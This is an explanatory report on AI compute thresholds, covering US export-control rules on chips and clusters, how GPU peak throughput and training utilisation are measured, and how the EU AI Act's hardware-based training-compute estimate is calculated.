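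An H100's peak throughput is twice as high with sparsity, and doubles again at 8 bits instead of 16. The words "without sparsity" rule out only the first doubling. That is enough for an owner of 30,000 H100s to be sure the cluster is below the threshold, although Nvidia's largest advertised figure would put it above. An owner of 60,000 cannot be sure, because the cluster is below the threshold at 16 bits and above it at 8.

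Specifying dense throughput narrows the chip count much less for Blackwell Ultra. The dense count still ranges from 6,700 to 40,000 chips, depending on numerical precision. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the threshold could be anywhere from 93 to 556 racks. At 4 bits, the choice between dense and sparse changes the count by only a third.

BIS thus settled the question that mattered less for newer chips. If it revived the clause, it could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding "at 16 bits" or multiplying by bit length, as it does for TPP. At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second equals a total of 1.6 billion TPP.

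### Spare, rented and planned chips

A theoretical peak does not depend on whether a chip is busy, so idle chips in connected servers count, including spares that an operator keeps running in case others fail. If a company installs 102,000 H100s but plans to use no more than 100,000 at a time, its dense 16-bit peak is 1.01 × 10^20 operations per second with the spares and 9.9 × 10^19 without them. The higher figure is the one to compare with the threshold. Spare chips in a storeroom have no network connection, so they presumably do not count until someone installs them.

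Chips that are installed but have no power yet are harder to classify, because an owner could argue that a machine without electricity has no capacity. That argument would rarely have helped under the 2024 proposal, because it also covered plans. According to the Federal Register notice, companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the following six months.

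A company with 80,000 H100s that plans to connect another 30,000 in May would raise its 16-bit peak from 7.9 × 10^19 to 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second. Its report for the quarter ending on 31 December would cover plans through 30 June, so it would have to include the expansion. If it planned to connect the chips in September instead, it would first include the expansion in its report for the quarter ending on 31 March. A second cluster with no fast link to the first would need its own calculation.

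A company that later fell below the thresholds could stop reporting only after filing seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would take almost two years.

Renting makes it less clear who must report. The executive order required the Commerce Department to collect reports on large clusters, including their location and total computing power, from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. A cloud company that owns a cluster clearly possesses it, even if customers use every chip. A customer who rents the whole cluster for a year arguably possesses it too, but one who rents a tenth of the machines for a week probably does not. BIS did not mention tenants when it described in the notice who would report. The owner should not subtract rented machines from the cluster's total, because they are still connected to the network.

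### Totals across shipments

A cluster test covers the machines in one network. Export controls can instead apply to the total TPP of all the chips a buyer receives, which prevents an exporter from dividing a large order into small ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, used this method. It allowed exporters to send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient in most countries without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Four shipments of 400 H100s would have totalled 25.3 million TPP, which was within the allowance. A fifth in the same year would have exceeded it by raising the total to 31.6 million. The limit applied even if the chips were in different buildings and the buyer had not connected any of them.

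Other parts of the rule used different totals:

- **Each country.** The Bureau of Industry and Security set country allocations in TPP, so the running total also covered buyers who had nothing to do with one another.
- **Large orders.** For some shipments to close US allies, the recipient had to certify that it would not pass the chips on or rent them out elsewhere. According to a summary on JD Supra, the certificate had to reach BIS before the first export if the cumulative total exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.
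- **Each corporate group.** Some approved data-centre companies could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside a list of allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured this as the aggregate TPP of the advanced chips that a company and its affiliates owned.

A group could exceed the 25 per cent limit without exporting any more chips. Suppose it owned 100,000 H100s and kept 24,000 of them, or 24 per cent, outside the listed countries. If it then retired 10,000 H100s at home, the share abroad would rise to 26.7 per cent. The group would therefore need an inventory of all its chips, including those it never exported.

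None of these totals applies today. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but the text stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that survive: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Exporters therefore cannot rely on the 26.9 million TPP allowance to ship without a licence.

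### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that removed the AI Diffusion Rule introduced its own total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not import a chip might therefore be able to rent one in another country. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way.

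The new section, § 744.24, applies when the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster, one data centre or several linked ones together can cross the threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

The total covers only the computing power that a data centre provides to these customers, which may be much less than the data centre holds. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company provides 11.1 million TPP and is below the threshold. If the customer rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence even if a data centre crosses the threshold after the chips arrive, so the operator has to keep a running total.

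The rule is less clear about how to count chips rented by several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Each has access to 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer, and in another to power for "companies", which suggests a combined total. The operator would be safer using the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

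The threshold is based on a cluster's capacity rather than its use. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a week crosses it, while one who rents 700 for a year does not, although the second customer could perform more than thirty times as many operations.

The rule also has its own test for combining sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and it mentions no minimum network speed. In the three-building example, a slower cable between B and C would take C out of the 2024 cluster, but C could still be a linked data centre if the company ran all three buildings as one service. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

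Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that TikTok's owner had used the rented chips through a data centre in Norway. A B200 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 36,000, so 2,000 of them have 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold. Their combined 16-bit peak is 4.5 × 10^18 operations per second, less than a twentieth of the 10^20 in the cluster proposal.

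Such a deal may not need a licence even if it crosses the threshold, because the requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use to choose what people see. A company like ByteDance could use the same chips for recommendations or to train a language model, and the aggregate TPP would be the same. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), data centres that already provided significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027.

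BIS wrote that the rule would prevent the use of chips at a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", where "SI", for super intelligence, is the rule's term for what most people call AI. The threshold is very low for training. At 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit peak, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running finished models or training smaller ones, or as an early warning that a customer is building up capacity.

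### The thresholds and the largest clusters

The table converts each aggregate threshold into chips. The last row uses 16-bit peaks, because the cluster proposal was not written in TPP.

| Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Blackwell Ultras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | In force | 12 million | 760 | 200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | Rescinded, never enforced | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
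| AI Diffusion Rule, certificate to BIS | Rescinded, never enforced | 253 million | 16,000 | 4,200 |
| Cluster reporting proposal | Never adopted | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 40,000 |

The largest clusters are well above all of these. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus, the largest AI cluster it knew of in March 2025, had about 200,000 chips. Most were H100s, so the dense 16-bit peak was roughly 2 × 10^20 operations per second, twice the proposed reporting threshold. Epoch AI also found that the performance of the leading clusters had been doubling about every nine months. If that pace continued, the largest cluster at the end of 2026 would have a peak of around 10^21, equivalent to a million H100s or 400,000 Blackwell Ultras.

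A cluster of that size must be reported whichever precision is used, since it is ten times over the threshold even at 16 bits. The choice of precision matters for the much larger number of companies with several thousand to a few tens of thousands of recent chips.

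## How much of the peak a training run uses

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, reports that language models typically train at 20 to 60 per cent of their chips' theoretical peak. To calculate a training run's operations from a cluster's capacity, a regulator needs to know the percentage for that run and how the developer measured it.

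### Model and hardware utilisation

Utilisation is achieved throughput divided by theoretical peak. Engineers use two versions of it, which differ in the operations they count.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, needs about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so the rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

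MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × dense peak per chip)

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator but counts every operation the chips perform, including any they repeat.

Chips repeat work mainly to save memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and a large model often produces too many to store. The software can discard most of them and run the forward pass again when it needs them, which engineers call activation recomputation. Full recomputation raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and the model learns nothing extra from the added two.

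Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model, and each H100 in the cluster handles 6,000 tokens per second. Each chip does 6 × 10^10 × 6,000 = 3.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the MFU is 36 per cent of the dense 16-bit peak. With full recomputation, the chip performs 4.8 × 10^14 operations per second, so the HFU is 49 per cent.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports measurements for a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s. Each training step took 49 seconds with full recomputation and 38 seconds with a method that repeated only a few operations that took little compute and divided some work more evenly among the chips. The faster version had an MFU of 56 per cent and an HFU of 57 per cent. From the step times, the slower version's MFU must have been about 43 per cent, but its HFU would have been about 58 per cent, so a regulator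 who saw only the HFU would not have noticed that the other version was 30 per cent faster.

Google's researchers proposed MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, partly to avoid this problem. They trained PaLM at 46.2 per cent MFU and 57.8 per cent HFU.

Two MFU figures may still not be comparable, because developers count the useful operations differently. The 6 × parameters rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention, which makes up 22 per cent of the 58 billion operations per token for a model with about 8 billion parameters. Leaving it out would lower an MFU of 45 per cent to 35 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does leave it out, but in Beam's set-up attention was only about 2 per cent of the total.

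Some tools also divide by a different length of time. For Google's TPU chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides only by the time the chips spent on the operations it counts. This excludes idle time, so the result is higher than an average over the whole run.

### Clock speed and bare matrix multiplication

When a chip reaches its power or temperature limit, its clock slows and its maximum throughput falls in proportion. If an H100 slowed from 1.83 GHz to 1.6 GHz, its maximum 16-bit throughput would fall from 989 to about 865 trillion operations per second.

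*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training throughput for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. The chips may have run below their maximum clock speed at night too, so the total loss from reduced clock speeds could be larger.

A better way to find a chip's practical limit is to have it multiply large matrices and do nothing else. *LLMQ* (2025) compares such tests with the datasheets of several Nvidia products:

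| Product | Measured rate as a share of the published peak |
|---|---|
| L40S, a data-centre card | about 75% (270 of 362 trillion operations per second) |
| DGX Spark, a desktop computer | about 70% |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 103% |
| RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card | 108% |

The two gaming cards probably ran at a higher clock rate than the one used to calculate their published peaks. A datasheet peak is therefore not always a physical limit, although no data-centre product in these tests came close to its published peak. An L40S that multiplies matrices at 75 per cent of its peak could not train a model at 80 per cent of that peak.

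An operator can also estimate utilisation from a chip's counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) does this by multiplying the share of time the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the clock rate to its maximum. If the tensor cores are active 60 per cent of the time at 90 per cent of the maximum clock rate, the estimated utilisation is 54 per cent. The result is closer to HFU than to MFU, since the cores are also active during recomputation. It also depends on which maximum clock rate is used. For an H100, dividing by the 1.98 GHz maximum of its ordinary units instead of the 1.83 GHz on which its matrix peak is based would make utilisation look about 8 per cent lower than it is.

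### Matrix shapes and waiting for memory

A chip cuts a large matrix into tiles of a fixed size and shares them among its processors. If the tiles are 128 rows high, a matrix with 130 rows needs two layers of tiles, and the chip fills the second layer with 126 rows of zeros, which wastes almost half of the arithmetic. The number of tiles matters too. An H100 has 132 processors, so it can finish 132 equal tiles in one round, but 133 tiles take two rounds and leave 131 processors idle in the second.

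Developers of large models can mostly avoid this by choosing convenient dimensions. Small models are harder to run efficiently, because they may not have enough work to fill the chip. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models that its developers trained on four H100s. Models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters had an MFU of 48 to 52 per cent. The smallest, with 160 million, processed tokens almost 15 times as fast as the largest but had a much lower MFU. (The 6-billion-parameter model's MFU was lower as well.)

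Memory is often a bigger constraint than shape. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to perform about 295 operations on each byte to keep its tensor cores busy at 16 bits. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about n ÷ 3 operations per byte, so roughly 900 rows are enough in principle, and the matrices in large language models are usually bigger. But a model also has many small steps between the multiplications, such as rescaling a list of numbers, which take only a few operations per byte and leave the tensor cores idle while they run.

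Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, raised MFU by up to 14 percentage points by improving the software for the rescaling step. Their version combines several operations, so that the chip loads the data only once. Some of the gain was indirect, because the new version also freed memory, which let them divide the model among the chips more efficiently.

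The A100 needs about 156 operations per byte to reach its peak, roughly half as many as the H100, so it can get close to that peak more easily. This may be one reason Hagemann and colleagues reached 70.5 per cent, a very high figure for training, with a 13-billion-parameter model on A100s. They measured only nine training steps, so their result leaves out any loss from failures.

Recommendation models use an especially small share of the peak because they spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables and do comparatively little arithmetic. In *EvoSkillRec* (2026), one such model trained at 1.43 per cent of the peak of six A800 chips.

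### Communication and pipeline gaps

In data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. The groups must combine their results before the next step. When Nvidia expanded a test of a 530-billion-parameter model from 280 to 2,240 A100s in this way, MFU fell from 56.0 to 54.2 per cent. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* notes that the chips could avoid nearly all of this loss by communicating while they calculate.

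Splitting a single matrix across chips needs much more communication, because the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Slower links therefore delay this kind of training the most. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained the model, stopped splitting matrices across chips during training and scheduled other communication to overlap with calculation.

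Developers can also put different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the early stages finish before the others. To shorten these gaps, the software divides each batch of text into smaller pieces, called micro-batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of time lost:

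idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (P + M − 1)

In a pipeline with 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the chips are idle 48 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of micro-batches to 128 cuts the idle time to about 10 per cent. Giving each chip several short groups of layers, rather than one long group, reduces it further.

Adding chips can make the gaps worse. If a developer doubles the number of model copies but keeps the batch the same size, each copy gets half as many micro-batches. When Meta did this with Llama 3, going from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, MFU fell from 43 to 41 per cent. MFU was 38 per cent in a final phase that used much longer passages of text.

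### Failures and restarts

All the chips in a large run normally work in sync, so one failure can stop the whole job. The operator then has to replace the faulty part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat any training steps completed since that copy was saved.

Llama 3's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 419 of them as unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered the run's utilisation by only about 1 per cent. This is compatible with the 90 per cent figure because the time Meta lost also includes planned maintenance.

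ByteDance did better, with 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. By contrast, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that took 57 days, although its MFU suggested it should have taken about 25.

Larger clusters fail more often. Erben and colleagues put the time between failures at about 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. If a cluster loses ten minutes to each failure, it loses about 6 per cent of its time when it fails every three hours and a third when it fails every half hour.

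Developers often report MFU for periods when the system is running normally, so the figure excludes losses from failures. Beam's MFU was 21 per cent in steady operation but 18 per cent once its developers included the slow steps after each restart.

These losses multiply. Suppose a run keeps 85 per cent of its peak after clock limits, 75 per cent of that after awkward shapes and memory delays, 90 per cent of that after communication, 90 per cent of that after pipeline gaps and 95 per cent of that after failures. Its overall utilisation is 49 per cent, although no single cause takes away more than a quarter.

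### Utilisation in named training runs

The table compares several language models. Nvidia's figures are benchmarks, while the others come from full training runs.

| Model | Chips | Precision of the peak | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2022) | 6,144 Google TPU v4 | 16 bits | 46% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 16 bits | 38–43% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, Nvidia benchmark | 2,048 H100s | 16 bits | 54% |
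| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, Nvidia benchmark | 2,048 H100s | 8 bits | 39% |
| EngGPT2, 16 billion (2026) | up to 512 A100s | 16 bits | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | B300s | 16 bits | 21% |

ByteDance also reported 55.2 per cent utilisation for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. MLPerf, the best-known contest for AI training systems, is less helpful here because it ranks systems by how long they take to train a model to a set quality and does not score utilisation.

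The two models from 2026 have the lowest figures, and their design is a likely reason. EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, and Beam's developers also count only the active parameters. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its matrix multiplications are smaller. The chips may also have to send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. A regulator who assumes 40 per cent for every run could overestimate the training compute of such a model by a factor of two.

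The choice of peak also affects Beam's MFU. Its developers divided by 2,250 trillion operations per second, the dense 16-bit peak of a version of the B300 called Max-Q. The figure usually given for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, is 2,500 trillion, which would give the same run an MFU of 19 per cent.

Utilisation can also vary widely within one project. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 per cent for the main phase of training and 14 per cent for a phase with longer texts. A later phase on carefully selected data ran at 8 per cent, partly because of extra processing that depended on the data.

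### Training at 8 and 4 bits

Lower precision usually makes training faster but reduces MFU, because peak throughput, the denominator of MFU, rises more than training speed. On 64 H100s, Nvidia measured 71,526 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 16 bits and 106,346 at 8 bits. The 8-bit version was 49 per cent faster, but its MFU was 40 per cent, compared with 54 per cent at 16 bits. In its instructions for a similar benchmark, Nvidia calculates MFU using the dense peak for each precision.

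*LLMQ* found that training at 8 bits gave a similar speed-up of about 50 per cent for sufficiently large models. The speed does not double because the chip has to convert and rearrange numbers, and some steps stay at higher precision.

For 4-bit training, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* instead divides useful throughput by the 16-bit peak. The result measures speed but doesn't show how fully the run uses the 4-bit circuits. If a Blackwell Ultra chip performs 2,000 trillion useful operations per second in a mostly 4-bit run, it reaches 80 per cent of its 16-bit peak but only 13 per cent of its 4-bit peak. A fast enough run could exceed 100 per cent under this convention, so developers who report utilisation for a low-precision run should always state which peak they used.

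### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on scores for those answers. Generating text makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units because the chip must read every active parameter from memory to produce one token. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte read. An H100 that generates one answer at a time can therefore use only about 0.3 per cent of its peak.

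Generating many answers together raises the limit, because the chip can reuse each parameter it reads. With 100 answers at once, the limit is about 34 per cent, before counting any other use of memory. Reading a prompt is much more efficient than writing an answer, since the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports 76 per cent MFU for PaLM when it processed large batches of input.

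Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured well below 10 per cent of the peak in the last stages of EngGPT2's training, which included fine-tuning and alignment. They blamed text generation, small batches and frequent pauses to synchronise the chips. These stages took less than 2 per cent of the chip time, so they hardly affected the total. Such stages could matter much more for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. If a run spent half its time at 40 per cent and half at 10, its average would be 25 per cent.

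### From capacity to training compute

Achieved throughput is the theoretical peak times utilisation, so the conversion from capacity to a total becomes:

training compute = theoretical peak × utilisation × seconds

The table shows how long a cluster at BIS's proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need to reach the EU's 10^25 operations and BIS's 10^26.

| Utilisation | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
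|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 60% | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 40% | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 20% | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 11.6 days | 116 days |

Leading training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. A cluster running at 40 per cent of its peak for 90 days needs a peak of 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second to reach 10^26 operations. That is about 32,500 H100s at 16-bit precision, a third of the number that would make the cluster itself reportable.

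Llama 3 is a useful check on the formula. Its 16,384 H100s had a combined dense 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, about a sixth of the proposed cluster threshold. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule puts its training at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 41 per cent utilisation, the chips would have needed 66 days, or 73 if they trained for only 90 per cent of the time. Both are within the usual two to four months.

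### The European Commission's hardware-based estimate

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) explained how to estimate the total in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers may calculate it from the model's design, usually with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, or from the hardware:

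C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the theoretical peak of each chip and U the average utilisation. A provider can use another method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, and it must document its assumptions.

Suppose a company trains a model on 8,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so:

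C = 8,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

The model is above the threshold, and it would still be above it if the true figure were 30 per cent lower.

The Commission does not say in the formula whether H is the dense or the sparse peak, or which precision to use. In an example with H100s, it uses 989 trillion operations per second, the dense 16-bit figure, and assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which is more than most of the full runs above achieved. A provider that copied this assumption for a run at 20 per cent would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

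Several other mistakes can push an estimate beyond the 30 per cent margin or close to it:

- **Using HFU.** The Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, so U should be the MFU. The HFU can be a third higher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of AI developers, also excludes recomputation.
- **Leaving out utilisation.** The same brief describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations. Taken literally, that overstates a run at 40 per cent by a factor of 2.5.
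- **Using the wrong reading.** Monitoring software often shows a "GPU utilisation" close to 100 per cent. This is usually the share of time that the chip was doing anything at all, and it is not a share of the peak.
- **Mismatched periods.** If L includes time lost to failures, U has to include it too. With Beam's figures, using 21 per cent instead of 18 would raise the estimate by 17 per cent.
- **Averaging different chips.** The Commission suggests a weighted average of the peaks when a cluster has several types of chip. This works only if they all have similar utilisation. For equal numbers of H100s at 40 per cent and A100s at 20, multiplying the two averages gives a result 15 per cent too low. Calculating each type separately avoids the error.

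The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who trains at 8 bits can reach 10^25 operations sooner on the same chips. For runs that mix precisions, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak throughput of the shortest format, which may overstate the total. That is safe for a regulator, but a provider can get a more accurate total by measuring useful operations per second and multiplying by the training time.

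Providers also have to include some work outside the main run. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the operations for all 100.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues used the hardware method for EngGPT2. The main phase took 235,000 A100-hours at 21 per cent of 312 trillion operations per second, or 5.5 × 10^22 operations. Later phases brought the total to 5.7 × 10^22, far below 10^25. The rule based on parameters gives 6 × 3 billion × 2.5 trillion = 4.5 × 10^22, which is about a fifth less than the reported figure and within the Commission's margin. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating both and taking their harmonic mean, which would be 5.0 × 10^22 here.

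### Mixing dense and sparse figures

An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second is running at 40 per cent of its dense 16-bit peak, or 20 per cent of its sparse peak. Either percentage gives the right answer if the provider multiplies it by the peak it came from. The company with 8,000 H100s could get any of these results:

| Peak used for H | Utilisation used for U | Training compute | Result |
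|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 989 trillion | 40% | 1.6 × 10^25 | Correct |
| Sparse, 1,979 trillion | 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 | Correct |
| Dense, 989 trillion | 20% | 8.2 × 10^24 | Half the true figure |
| Sparse, 1,979 trillion | 40% | 3.3 × 10^25 | Twice the true figure |

In the third row, the company would wrongly conclude that its model was below the EU threshold. The mistake is easy to make when one team measures utilisation and another copies the peak from a datasheet. An auditor can catch it by multiplying H by U and comparing the product with the useful operations per second per chip in the developer's logs. Here the product is 198 trillion, which should be half the logged rate.

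The same error can occur between precisions. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second for both 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity and 8-bit arithmetic without it, so a utilisation of 20 per cent could refer to either. Multiplying by 1,979 trillion gives the right total in both cases, but multiplying by 989 trillion, the 16-bit peak without sparsity, gives half the right total.

If a developer trains with 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, but they also tell providers to use the sparse peak. These instructions are consistent only if the utilisation figure excludes the skipped operations. Otherwise, using the sparse peak adds them to the total.

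## What a peak figure misses and what rules have added

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same dense peak and TPP, but the H200 can generate text about 40 per cent faster because it reads its memory faster. A theoretical peak counts only arithmetic, so BIS has also set limits, at various times, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, how much arithmetic it does per square millimetre and how fast it reads memory.

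### Two chips with the same peak

The H100 and H200 contain the same processor, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the H200 has six stacks of a newer type.

Suppose each chip runs a trained model with 70 billion parameters and uses 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all 70 billion bytes and performs two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total.

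| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Time to read the parameters | 20.9 milliseconds | 14.6 milliseconds |
| Most tokens per second | 48 | 69 |

The arithmetic units on both chips are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so doubling the peak would barely increase the chips' speed. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each number many times after reading it. Arithmetic then usually limits the speed, and the two chips run at about the same rate.

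### The chip-to-chip transfer rate

BIS's October 2022 rule listed a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The transfer rate is the total data the chip can send and receive each second over all its connections, except those to its working memory. This second condition was probably meant to catch chips that work well in large clusters, since training one model across many chips requires them to exchange data constantly.

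Nvidia's A100 has twelve links to other chips, which each carry 50 GB/s if both directions count, and a 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the server:

12 × 50 + 64 = 664 GB/s

Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with eight links instead of twelve. Its rate was 8 × 50 + 64 = 464 GB/s, so it was not on the list, although its 16-bit peak matched the A100's. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100.

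Limiting the speed of links between chips turned out to be a weak restriction. DeepSeek reduced the communication its training needed and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips the 2022 rule didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The Bureau dropped the transfer rate as a condition, so a chip that is fast enough at arithmetic now needs a licence "no matter whether the part can efficiently connect to other processors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

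BIS told one commenter that it "retains this parameter", meaning the transfer rate, but the new thresholds contain only TPP and performance density, and exporters should follow those. Entry 3A991, which covers less sensitive chips, still has a transfer rate threshold of 150 GB/s. Companies that apply for the more lenient review of January 2026 must also state the rate, under the name "interconnect bandwidth", but there is no limit on it.

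### Performance density

BIS added performance density in October 2023 because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. The measure is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and its processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

If a manufacturer split that processor into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,950, below the main threshold of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is on the list if its density is at least 5.92, so all four would need a licence.

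The rule does not fully close the loophole. If the manufacturer made ten chips instead, each would have a TPP of 1,580 and fall below the lowest threshold, whatever its density. Ten chips are harder to package and connect than four, so the rule makes the workaround more expensive.

Manufacturers can also lower the density by switching off arithmetic units and leaving the chip the same size. Nvidia did this with the H20.

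### The H20

Nvidia developed the H20 for China soon after the 2023 rule. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* (2025) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Dividing that by the H100's area gives a density of 2.9, which matches the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

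A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is on the list only if its density is 3.2 or more, so the H20, whose density was lower, was not listed. If its TPP had been 1.4 per cent higher, it would have reached 2,400, where a density of 1.6 is enough for a chip to be listed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

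| | H20 | H100 SXM | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,800 | 15% |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 15% |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 119% |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links because BIS no longer limited link speed. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the H20 at 900 GB/s, compared with 400 GB/s for the A800.

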